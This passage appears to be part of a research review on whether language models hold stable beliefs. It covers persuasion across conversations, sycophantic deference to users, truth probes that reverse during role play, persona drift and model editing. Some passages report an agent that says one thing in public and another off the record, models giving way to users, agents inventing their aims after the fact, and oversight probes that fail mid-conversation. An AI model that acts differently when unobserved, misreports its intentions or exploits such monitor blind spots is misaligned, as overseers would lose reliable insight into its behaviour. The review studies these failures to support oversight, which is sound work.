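*AMEL* (2026) controls for noise better. It asked models to judge items with no history, and again after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, 90% of which were "no" in one condition. It repeated each item ten times per condition. Without a history, 95.9% of the repeated answers matched the majority answer, so the study could distinguish the effect of the history from ordinary variation. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) used a similar control when it asked models to interpret ambiguous behaviour. Models gave more certain answers to the same final request after a dialogue than without one,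 even though the dialogue supplied no new evidence.

A real shift in belief can still be reasonable. Geng and colleagues had models write the dilemmas so that several options were plausible and none was obviously right. A person might sensibly change sides on such a question after ten rounds of argument. Half of the discussions concerned possibly unsafe requests. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused these, and its refusals helped convince the other model that a request might be harmful. Part of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been towards caution. Geng and colleagues do not settle which beliefs should change over a long conversation and which should stay fixed.

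Some of the reading results are harder to defend as learning from evidence. In a smaller experiment with ten of the political questions, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most related to each question, Grok 4 still changed its position 83–90% of the time. They infer that a text's general outlook matters more than what it says about the topic. But the related sentences alone also changed 77–90% of positions, so either seems to be enough to cause a shift.

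*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that conversations between models drift from disagreement towards friendliness, with a negativity score falling from 0.311 to 0.128. Two models in a debate may therefore converge because their conversation has become more agreeable. One case in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) suggests that an agent can change its position in public without changing what it says elsewhere. The agent first took the stance "do not promote", then reversed it in public, citing momentum and its leaders' support. Its off-the-record comments kept stressing proper procedure, and from the third turn they mostly contradicted its public statements.

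More text doesn't always produce a larger shift. In *AMEL*, the effect was about the same after 50 earlier judgements as after 5. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) repeated a piece of context many times and found that the model's next-token probabilities eventually stopped changing. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a steady stated position that a model's actions have settled.

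### When the truth direction reverses

The political and moral positions a model states depend on values as well as facts, and they show only what the model says, not what it represents internally. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions and read the activations of Gemma 3 27B as a conversation progressed.

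They began with yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They ran each question once with "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "No", and saved the activations at the answer word. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones and so found a truth direction, which they call a factuality direction.

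Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe only on questions without earlier conversation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", asked for the opposite of every real answer, and gave two examples, the probe scored false answers above true ones. It had perhaps learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, with the true answers still labelled as true, and used the improved probe in their main experiments.

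They summarised its readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability, and the sum runs over all the questions q. If the probe gives 2 to the correct answer and −3 to the wrong one, the question adds 5 to the margin. If those scores become −1 and 2 later in the conversation, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the probe mostly rates the wrong answers as truer.

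The researchers tried this on two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither of them, and the researchers simply put the text into its context as if it had. In both conversations the margin for general questions stayed positive, while the margin for questions about the conversation's own subject became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way, as these percentages of correct answers show:

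| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The "correct" answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is no, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to that objection, and the answers to them reversed completely.

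The result was similar when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself, but much weaker when the model had only written a story. The readings hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speakers alternated.

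The reversal can also be partly undone. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model it had been under evaluation, followed by a reply in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin for the chakra questions moved part of the way back towards the truth, but the margin for general questions unexpectedly fell.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role play, in which the activations change to suit the part the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The swings in the argument support this interpretation, since it would be odd for a belief to reverse with every message.

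A simpler possibility is that the probe still doesn't detect truth. Training on opposite day teaches it to ignore one way the expected answer can differ from the true one, but a conversation about chakras is another, and the probe had no examples of it. The steady readings for general facts don't rule this out, because even a model posing as a god would be expected to answer a physics question correctly. Jayabahu's deception game raised the same problem, and the remedy was to train a probe on both kinds of conversation. Training a probe partly on role play might show that Gemma's activations still distinguish true claims about chakras from false ones.

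On either reading, an overseer's probe that would flag a false claim in a fresh chat can classify the same claim as true later on. Probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, did even worse, and after a long conversation they often scored below chance on general facts too.

Steering was also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed the model towards "yes" in a fresh chat. After the chakras conversation, the same push moved it towards "no". After the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as intended, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The margin score uses a different direction, and the experiment doesn't show whether the truth direction itself affects what the model says.

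The study covers only a few conversations, several of them deliberately extreme. But *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found a related problem in ordinary trivia questions. Tran trained a probe on a model's first answers to predict whether they were right, then left it unchanged as the chat went on. When a user asked Qwen2.5 7B to answer again and it kept a wrong answer, the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reading seems to follow the answer the model keeps rather than the true one. Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise, but the effect didn't hold up in four other models on questions outside the probe's training data.

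### Support from other beliefs

Some beliefs withstand a conversation better than others. Graded belief stability, the measure by Dies and colleagues mentioned earlier, is meant to capture this difference. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

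They start by training a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. Statements that register as true count as the model's beliefs. Those that register as true or neither form a larger set, X, of everything the model does not reject. For a belief P and each other statement x in X, they run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model, and a further probe estimates the probability of P given x. The score is

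γ(P) = (number of statements x in X, other than P, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X other than P).

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. Suppose the model believes "Oslo is in Norway" and there are ten other statements it does not reject. If the probability of the belief stays above t given seven of them and falls below t given the other three, its graded stability is 0.7.

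A low score can have two causes, which the score doesn't distinguish. A sensible reasoner who supposes that "Oslo is in Sweden" should doubt that Oslo is in Norway, so a low score in this case reflects an unresolved conflict. But X also contains statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." If supposing this makes a model doubt that Oslo is in Norway, its belief is unstable in the sense that irrelevant text can shift it.

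Dies and colleagues tested twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. It makes sense that cities scored highest, since a city's location tends to be clear-cut. The absolute scores are less informative than their order, because estimating the conditional probabilities in another way moved most scores towards 1.

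How strongly a model held a belief explained less than half of the variation in stability, so the score measures more than confidence. The remaining variation was positively correlated for 99% of pairs of models, meaning that different models tended to have beliefs about the same things that were unusually fragile for how strongly they were held. Some of that agreement could come from the wording of the statements or from using the same kind of probe for every model.

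To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that a model held equally strongly but that differed in stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true or false, then challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might. They measured movement as the average size of the change in the original answer's probability after each challenge. If that probability went from 0.90 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.60, the movement would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.13.

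The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. An overseer could use the score to choose which beliefs to test more thoroughly, but it wouldn't reliably predict whether an argument will change a particular answer.

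Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and stability, so an overseer can't count on larger models being steadier. In the Gemma family, the reversal of the truth direction was clearest in the 27-billion-parameter model, weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from ability by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model only has to stay consistent with its choice. Size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did.

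### Learning from a user or giving way

How far a model should change its belief when a user disagrees depends on how good the user's word is as evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that models sensibly changed their stated probabilities less, by 2 to 5 percentage points, when new information began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt stated it outright. However, more of the probabilities also moved in the wrong direction, so the models weren't simply giving hearsay less weight.

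*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. Models were asked for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a prompt. The first gave only neutral evidence, the second added that a named third party expected the outcome, and the third attributed that opinion to the user instead. If a model shifts its estimate as much for the user as for the third party, it may be treating the opinion as evidence. A larger shift for the user suggests deference.

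They measured movement in log odds (the logit function that Smolin and Wilder used). The table converts each average movement into the probability a model would state if it had started at 50%.

| Model | Third party expects it | User expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |

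For the first three models, the extra movement is small enough that a user's better knowledge of the situation might justify it. Such knowledge doesn't justify the gap for Llama 3.2 3B, which moved 13 points in response to the user but didn't respond to the third party.

Deference to the user sometimes made the models' updates more rational by accident. Atwell and colleagues used each model's own probabilities to calculate what Bayes' theorem required. For example, if the calculation gives 70% but the model's answer is 60%, a user's opinion that pushes the answer to 66% reduces the error, even though the model moved for a bad reason. The user's opinion usually reduced the error in answers that had moved too little on the evidence and increased it in answers that had moved too far.

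Tran separated the disagreement in a user's reply from any answer that comes with it. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. The table shows what happened after different replies.

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer was correct and asks again | 2 | 8 |
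| Says only that the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Challenges the model and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Challenges the model and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The model abandoned 60% of its right answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, so it is hard to describe this as learning. When the user stated an answer without comment, the model switched from a wrong answer to the user's correct one 70% of the time, and from a right answer to the user's wrong one 65% of the time. If it believed its right answers, we would expect it to resist the false suggestions much more.

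Other results show such resistance. When the user challenged its answer and suggested another, Qwen corrected 80% of its errors if the suggestion was right and lost 25% of its right answers if the suggestion was wrong. Under the same kind of challenge, Phi-4 did better, correcting about 50 of 60 errors and losing 8 of about 140 right answers. The models must somehow distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, even though the user sounds equally sure of both. This is better evidence of stable beliefs than a refusal to change would be, because a model that rejected every suggestion would also resist correction.

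*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Some models defer more than others, and how much they should defer may depend on the task and on what users want, but no model should defer more often when it is more confident. A model that defers on 50% of the answers it holds with 60% confidence and on 20% of those it holds with 90% confidence would pass, but it would fail if the two rates were reversed, whatever its overall level of deference.

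In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), a user argued for wrong solutions to problems that ChatGPT could solve. ChatGPT failed to defend the truth in 24% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 50% on one set of logic problems. It failed only slightly less often in cases where it had rejected the user's solution when asked about it beforehand.

Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, 2025) tested this by hiding models' earlier answers from them, which is impossible with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they could see that they had chosen it. They also gave contrary advice far more weight than supporting advice. Neither tendency is consistent with Bayes' theorem, since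 having given an answer is no evidence that it is true. Together, the two tendencies explain how the same model can keep an answer too firmly in one chat and give it up too easily in another. They may also help explain why *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' probabilities were often more accurate before they received additional information.

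Errors that survive a second request are hard to remove without supplying the answer. Qwen kept 81 errors after Tran asked for an answer a second time. Further requests corrected two of them by the fifth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. The new-chat result is weak evidence because the model always picked its most probable token, so it would be expected to repeat itself. Stating the correct answer fixed 75–95% of these errors, depending on the phrasing.

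Tran also gave four models, including Qwen, a sentence from a reference document instead of a statement from the user. Sentences that contained the correct answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors. Sentences without it fixed at most 12% and led the models to abandon up to 70% of their correct answers.

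## Whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or the character

Gemma 3 27B gave opposite answers about chakras in a fresh chat and in a long conversation on the subject, so no single answer to "Does Gemma believe in chakras?" fits both. The weights were the same, but the text and the character the model was playing differed. A person who gave both sets of answers would have changed their mind or lied. But two chats with a model can run at the same moment with nothing passing between them, so we have to decide whether any one thing holds both beliefs before we can say that the model contradicts itself.

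### Weights, hardware and conversations

Chalmers, who proposed the term quasi-belief, looked for the best candidate for the holder of a belief. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his criteria. The holder should process the user's words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be coherent, have the beliefs it appears to have, and form a single system.

He rejects the weights as the holder of beliefs because they define an abstract function, don't change during a conversation, and behave so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits them. The last objection is the most serious for oversight, but it applies to some beliefs more than others. Instances that disagree about chakras may still agree about where Strasbourg is. So some beliefs may belong to the model, and others to the conversation or the character.

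Hardware is also a poor candidate for what holds a belief. A server in New York and another in Texas may handle successive parts of the same conversation, and each serves many other users at once. Congdon considers the search for a physical location futile.

Chalmers attributes beliefs to the conversation thread. Suppose a service starts a chat with a fast model and then switches to a slower reasoning model. The change of weights creates a second instance, but Chalmers counts both instances as parts of one thread, which holds the beliefs throughout.

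Beckmann and Butlin object that the second model inherits only the text. As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each token, which attention uses to process later tokens. Another model can't use these numbers, so it has to process the whole conversation again with its own weights. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A model that took over after "His hunger" would not inherit that plan and might end the line with "habit". This is a strong objection to the view that the thread holds beliefs. It also means that an overseer who has measured a belief has to measure it again after a switch of models.

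The philosopher Jonathan Birch also rejects the instance as the believer. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of the calculation to the next, which is too little for any lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides far richer connections. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 attention heads each, so the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to the 100 tokens before it. Each link carries 128 numbers.

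This doesn't fully answer Birch, because the same weights would compute nearly the same numbers again from the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin themselves rely on this to explain how an instance survives a move between servers. For oversight, though, it is enough that states formed earlier in a conversation affect what the model does later, as in the rhyme, whether or not an instance is a lasting individual.

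### Role play and its limits

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the model itself believes anything. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. If a model's weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it now names France as world champions, Shanahan and colleagues say it is playing a character who believes this, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed it. They argue that the model has no true voice behind its characters, so it is "role-play all the way down". The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

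They still think an overseer can distinguish kinds of falsehood by generating the reply several times. A model making things up will give very different answers, while one playing an honest but misinformed character will give much the same answer each time. A deceptive character may also be consistent with one listener, but it has to adapt to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can expose the lies.

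The account does not easily explain why so many different characters would name France. Shanahan and colleagues themselves mention incorrect information encoded in the weights. If that information shapes what the model writes as an assistant, a sports reporter and a quizmaster, it meets the working definition of a stable belief and belongs to something the characters share.

They also limited their account to base models and warned that post-training might blur the line between the model and its characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users are in effect dealing with that character. Because the Assistant appears in nearly every chat, it is a better candidate for holding beliefs than a character that exists for a single story.

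Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions of the view that beliefs belong to a persona. On the first, a belief belongs to one persona within one conversation, and if the chat pushes the model into a different persona, a new believer replaces the old one. The main objection is that the new persona can draw on everything the old one wrote and on the activations stored earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and most people regard him as the same man.

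On the other view, the persona is a single believer in every chat where the model adopts it, even though the chats share no memory. If one user tells the assistant that a new law has passed and another tells it that the law has failed, the same believer holds both beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. Even if this view is coherent, an overseer could not infer from one chat what the persona believes in another.

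*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing historical roles changes what a model treats as true. According to Beckmann and Butlin, prompts, examples and ordinary character training all produced convincing roles but left the model's representations of truth largely intact. These representations changed more broadly in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles, such as Charles Darwin, from deeper personas.

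This is hard to reconcile with the chakras conversation, in which the probe's truth readings reversed. That conversation may have pushed Gemma into a deeper persona, or the probe may not have been measuring truth at all.

### The assistant as a place in activation space

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how close a model is to its assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each character answered 240 questions under five versions of its instructions. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the responses in which it stayed in role, separately for each character, and then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between characters,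 although each model has thousands of activations per layer.

The main direction was very similar in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average over the other characters.

Next, they followed models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

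The researchers could also stop the drift by setting a minimum position τ on the axis and adjusting the activations h at several layers:

h ← h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the model's position v · h is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3v and moves the position to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

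Beckmann and Butlin used the axis to test what makes a persona persist. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious and, without changing the text, moved the stored activations for the model's own earlier words about 15% towards the assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The experiment covers only one conversation and one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations and that the model doesn't simply infer it afresh from the text.

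For a persona to count as the same believer across chats, it needs boundaries that make clear when the model has left it. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the assistant occupies a region to which the model tends to return, but grant that the evidence is partial. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. In one chat, Qwen played an insider-trading broker, drifted back to the assistant range after several practical questions, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The assistant may be one end of a continuous scale rather than a region with a border. The three models Lu and colleagues tested were also relatively small and did not use reasoning, so the strongest current systems could behave differently.

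### How far instances of one model agree

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how much a belief varies between instances that start from the same facts. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each of their three domains: kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case, they sampled five openings in which the model reasoned about how likely the event was, without having to give a number. They then asked for a probability and sampled five separate answers from each opening, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

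They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers to one case came from the openings:

share = variance between openings / (variance between openings + variance within openings).

Suppose the averages for the five openings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the answers that follow any one opening also have a standard deviation of 5 points. Both variances are 25, so the share of the variance due to the opening is 25/50, or 0.5. The actual shares were typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

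That figure leaves out differences between cases. A model might put one patient's chance of illness between 8% and 12% and another's between 60% and 70%, whatever the opening. Every instance would then rate the second patient as more likely to be ill, but the share could still be 0.5.

A second experiment tested how much agreement remained. For each case, Smolin and Wilder sampled twenty openings and gave the model all sixteen of their prompts after each one. As in their main test, they predicted decisions from likelihood answers and likelihood answers from decisions. They based these predictions on responses from either the same opening or another opening for the same case. Responses from another opening were usually still useful, but those from the same opening generally gave better predictions, in some cases by a large margin.

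An estimate of a patient's risk belongs partly to the model, since all its instances share the same weights and see the same patient profile, and partly to the instance that reasoned to a particular number. The instance's part could simply reflect what the opening of its reasoning contains. If an opening dwells on the patient's age, any reader might give a higher estimate. Researchers could check this by giving one model's openings to another. If the second model's estimates moved in the same way, the shift would come from the written argument and not from anything particular to the first model.

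### A secret that nobody writes down

An opening stays in the context, where the model can read it again, but a model can also appear to make a commitment that it never writes down. Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. They argued that a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without picking an object at the start. If the user gives up and generates the final reply several times, the chatbot should sometimes name different objects, each consistent with all its answers.

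Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model a numbered list of ten items, told it to choose one secretly and keep to it, and had another model ask the questions. The items were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version and named things with listed attributes in the other. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had selected. They kept the reply out of the main game, so it could not help the model remember.

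If the item named in the copies changes four times over ten turns, the drift rate is 40%. The table shows the average drift rate and the percentage of games in which another model judged that the answers contradicted each other.

| Model | Drift, numbers | Drift, things | Contradictions, numbers | Contradictions, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed 1.6 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 42.9 | 0 |
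| Seed 1.6, reasoning | 28.6 | 11.1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 81.0 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 54.3 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71.2 | 33.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o never contradicted itself, but the item it named changed at least once in every game. A user who saw only its answers would have had no reason to doubt that it had a secret item. Reasoning often reduced contradictions but didn't reliably reduce this drift. Luo and colleagues suspect that overthinking is the cause. Another possible cause is that chat software often removes a model's earlier reasoning from the context, including any note of the item it chose.

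The models without reasoning always picked their most probable token, so random choice can't explain their drift. Forgetting can't fully explain Claude's 100% either, since a player who picked afresh from ten numbers each turn would repeat the previous number about a tenth of the time. Claude may have responded in some systematic way to the unusual request for an item's position in the list. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

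The model kept to its choice when Luo and colleagues put the selected item into the context. Without that item, nothing in the text favoured one remaining item over another. Suppose the list contains 12, 35, 48 and 71, and the model has said only that its number is even. Both 12 and 48 still fit, and the model's weights don't favour either. The weights do favour Paris as the capital of France, so drift in such choices is little evidence against stable factual beliefs.

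If an overseer asks an agent at the end of a long task what it was trying to achieve, the agent may come up with an aim on the spot that fits everything it has done. The answer could sound sincere and still not describe anything that guided the work, so it is weak evidence of what the agent intended.

Models can keep some unwritten commitments, as Claude did when it planned a rhyme, though it only had to keep that plan for one line. Training can also help models keep them. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,009 games, penalising it when its probabilities for the ten items moved away from their starting values. Its drift rate fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game.

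### Which beliefs to measure again

An overseer can reasonably test some beliefs once, across a good sample of chats, and expect other instances to share them. The best candidates are beliefs about facts where many training texts agree, the model answers correctly in varied wordings, and it also knows related facts. Gemma's answers to general questions, for instance, stayed mostly correct even after the chakras conversation. Before attributing such a belief to the model, the overseer should test it with several personas as well as several wordings. If the answers vary little between personas, the overseer doesn't need to decide which persona holds the belief.

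Other beliefs need to be measured in the conversation where they matter. These include what the model learned from the user or a document, estimates it reached through long reasoning, and its current plans. They also include its claims on subjects where the conversation has pushed it toward one view, and its claims about itself, which may depend on the identity it has been given (for example, a tester can tell Gemini that it is Qwen).

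A fresh chat can't measure these beliefs, because it creates a different instance. The overseer can instead copy the whole conversation and ask the copy the question, as Luo and colleagues did, which leaves the original undisturbed. It is better to ask several copies, because tokens are sampled at random and the answers may vary. If they do, the model probably had no settled answer. If the copies agree, the overseer knows how this instance tends to answer, but still has to check whether its actions match.

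*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and warns that probes may become less reliable away from the standard assistant. Truth may not vary across personas in this way, but a truth probe tested only on the assistant could have the same problem. An overseer could use the Assistant Axis to detect when a conversation has moved outside the range where the probe was tested.

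## Changing beliefs by editing or retraining

Besides measuring a model's existing beliefs by rewording questions or reading probes, researchers can try to change a belief and see what else changes. Suppose they alter a model's weights so that it places Strasbourg in Germany. If the model treats this as true, it should give the city the German dialling code, +49, and advise a tenant there on German rental law. It should still quote prices in euros, which both countries use, and place Paris in France. A model that says "Strasbourg is in Germany" but advises the tenant on French law has learned to repeat the sentence without changing its belief.

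A successful change is stronger evidence than a failed one. If the change carries through to the claim's consequences, the model can hold the kind of state that oversight needs, at least for that claim. A failure may mean that the model has no such state or that the method missed it, so it helps to compare methods that work in very different ways.

### Editing a single fact in the weights

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's list of numbers separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, argued that models store facts in the MLP blocks. They located facts by causal tracing, in which the researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower",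 so that the model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then repeats the noisy run, restoring the original activations at one token and one layer at a time, and records how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. It recovered especially far when they restored the outputs of middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix of weights, W, in one such block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to another type of language model, describes the matrix as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, k, is the list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value, v = Wk, carries information about it. ROME takes the subject's key, k\*, and searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model give the new answer. It then adds a matrix Δ to W so that

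(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

In its simplest form, the added matrix is

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*).

The first bracket is the gap between the value the subject should have and its current value. The rest of the formula applies that change to any key in proportion to how far the key points in the direction of k\*. This matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this distinctive pattern to identify the edited layer.

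Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The subject's key is (1, 0), its current value is (2, 1) and the value we want is (5, 1), so the gap is (3, 0). The edit adds three times a key's first number to the first number of its value. This changes the subject's value to (5, 1), as intended. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.5, 1) unintentionally has 1.5 added to the first number of its value. The full version of ROME reduces such side effects by using statistics on how the keys of other subjects vary.

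Meng and colleagues tested whether a model still gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded, and whether it kept its old answers about similar subjects. Ordinary further training made the model GPT-J give the new answer every time, but GPT-J then answered nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrongly. ROME did well on both tests, while every other method they tried failed at least one.

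A newer method, AlphaEdit, protects other facts more directly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to represent local editing in a comparison of several methods. It collects keys from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia and confines the edit to their null space, which consists of the directions at right angles to all of them. If K₀ contains the collected keys and P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a key lying in the null space, then PK₀ = 0 and

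(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

Every collected key therefore keeps its old value. In the two-number example, protecting the key (0.5, 1) leaves only the direction (1, −0.5). The edit now adds 3 × (first number − half the second number), which is 3 for the subject's key and 0 for the protected one. With so many real keys, hardly any direction is exactly at right angles to all of them, so the method uses directions in which the collected keys have almost no component.

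### What a correct edit would change

Tests that use rewording and similar subjects don't cover the consequences of an edit, such as Strasbourg's dialling code. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced a test for these. It found that the leading editing methods mostly failed to change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the context worked better. This is unsurprising, because ROME and AlphaEdit fit one subject to one new answer without working out what else would have to be true. AlphaEdit's constraint could even preserve the old dialling code if one of the protected keys carries it.

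It is also unclear whether a successful edit shows where a belief was stored. Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had located the facts, and took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the location given by tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best for editing a fact. Tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model recalls a fact. An edit only has to override that information at some point, and several layers may allow this because each one adds its output to numbers that later layers take as input. A successful edit at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, therefore doesn't show that layer 6 held the belief.

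In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues ask what would make an edit correct. Researchers usually take their goal from philosophers' work on belief revision, which requires beliefs to remain consistent as new information arrives. But some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, the instruction "make the model believe that Strasbourg is in Germany" doesn't specify whether the city became German last year or has been German continuously since 1871. In the first case, the model should keep its history of the two world wars, while in the second it has to revise much of that history.

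Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with editing language models' beliefs. Some concern the tests, which often use imprecise claims such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Others concern the assumption that language models have editable beliefs.

### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

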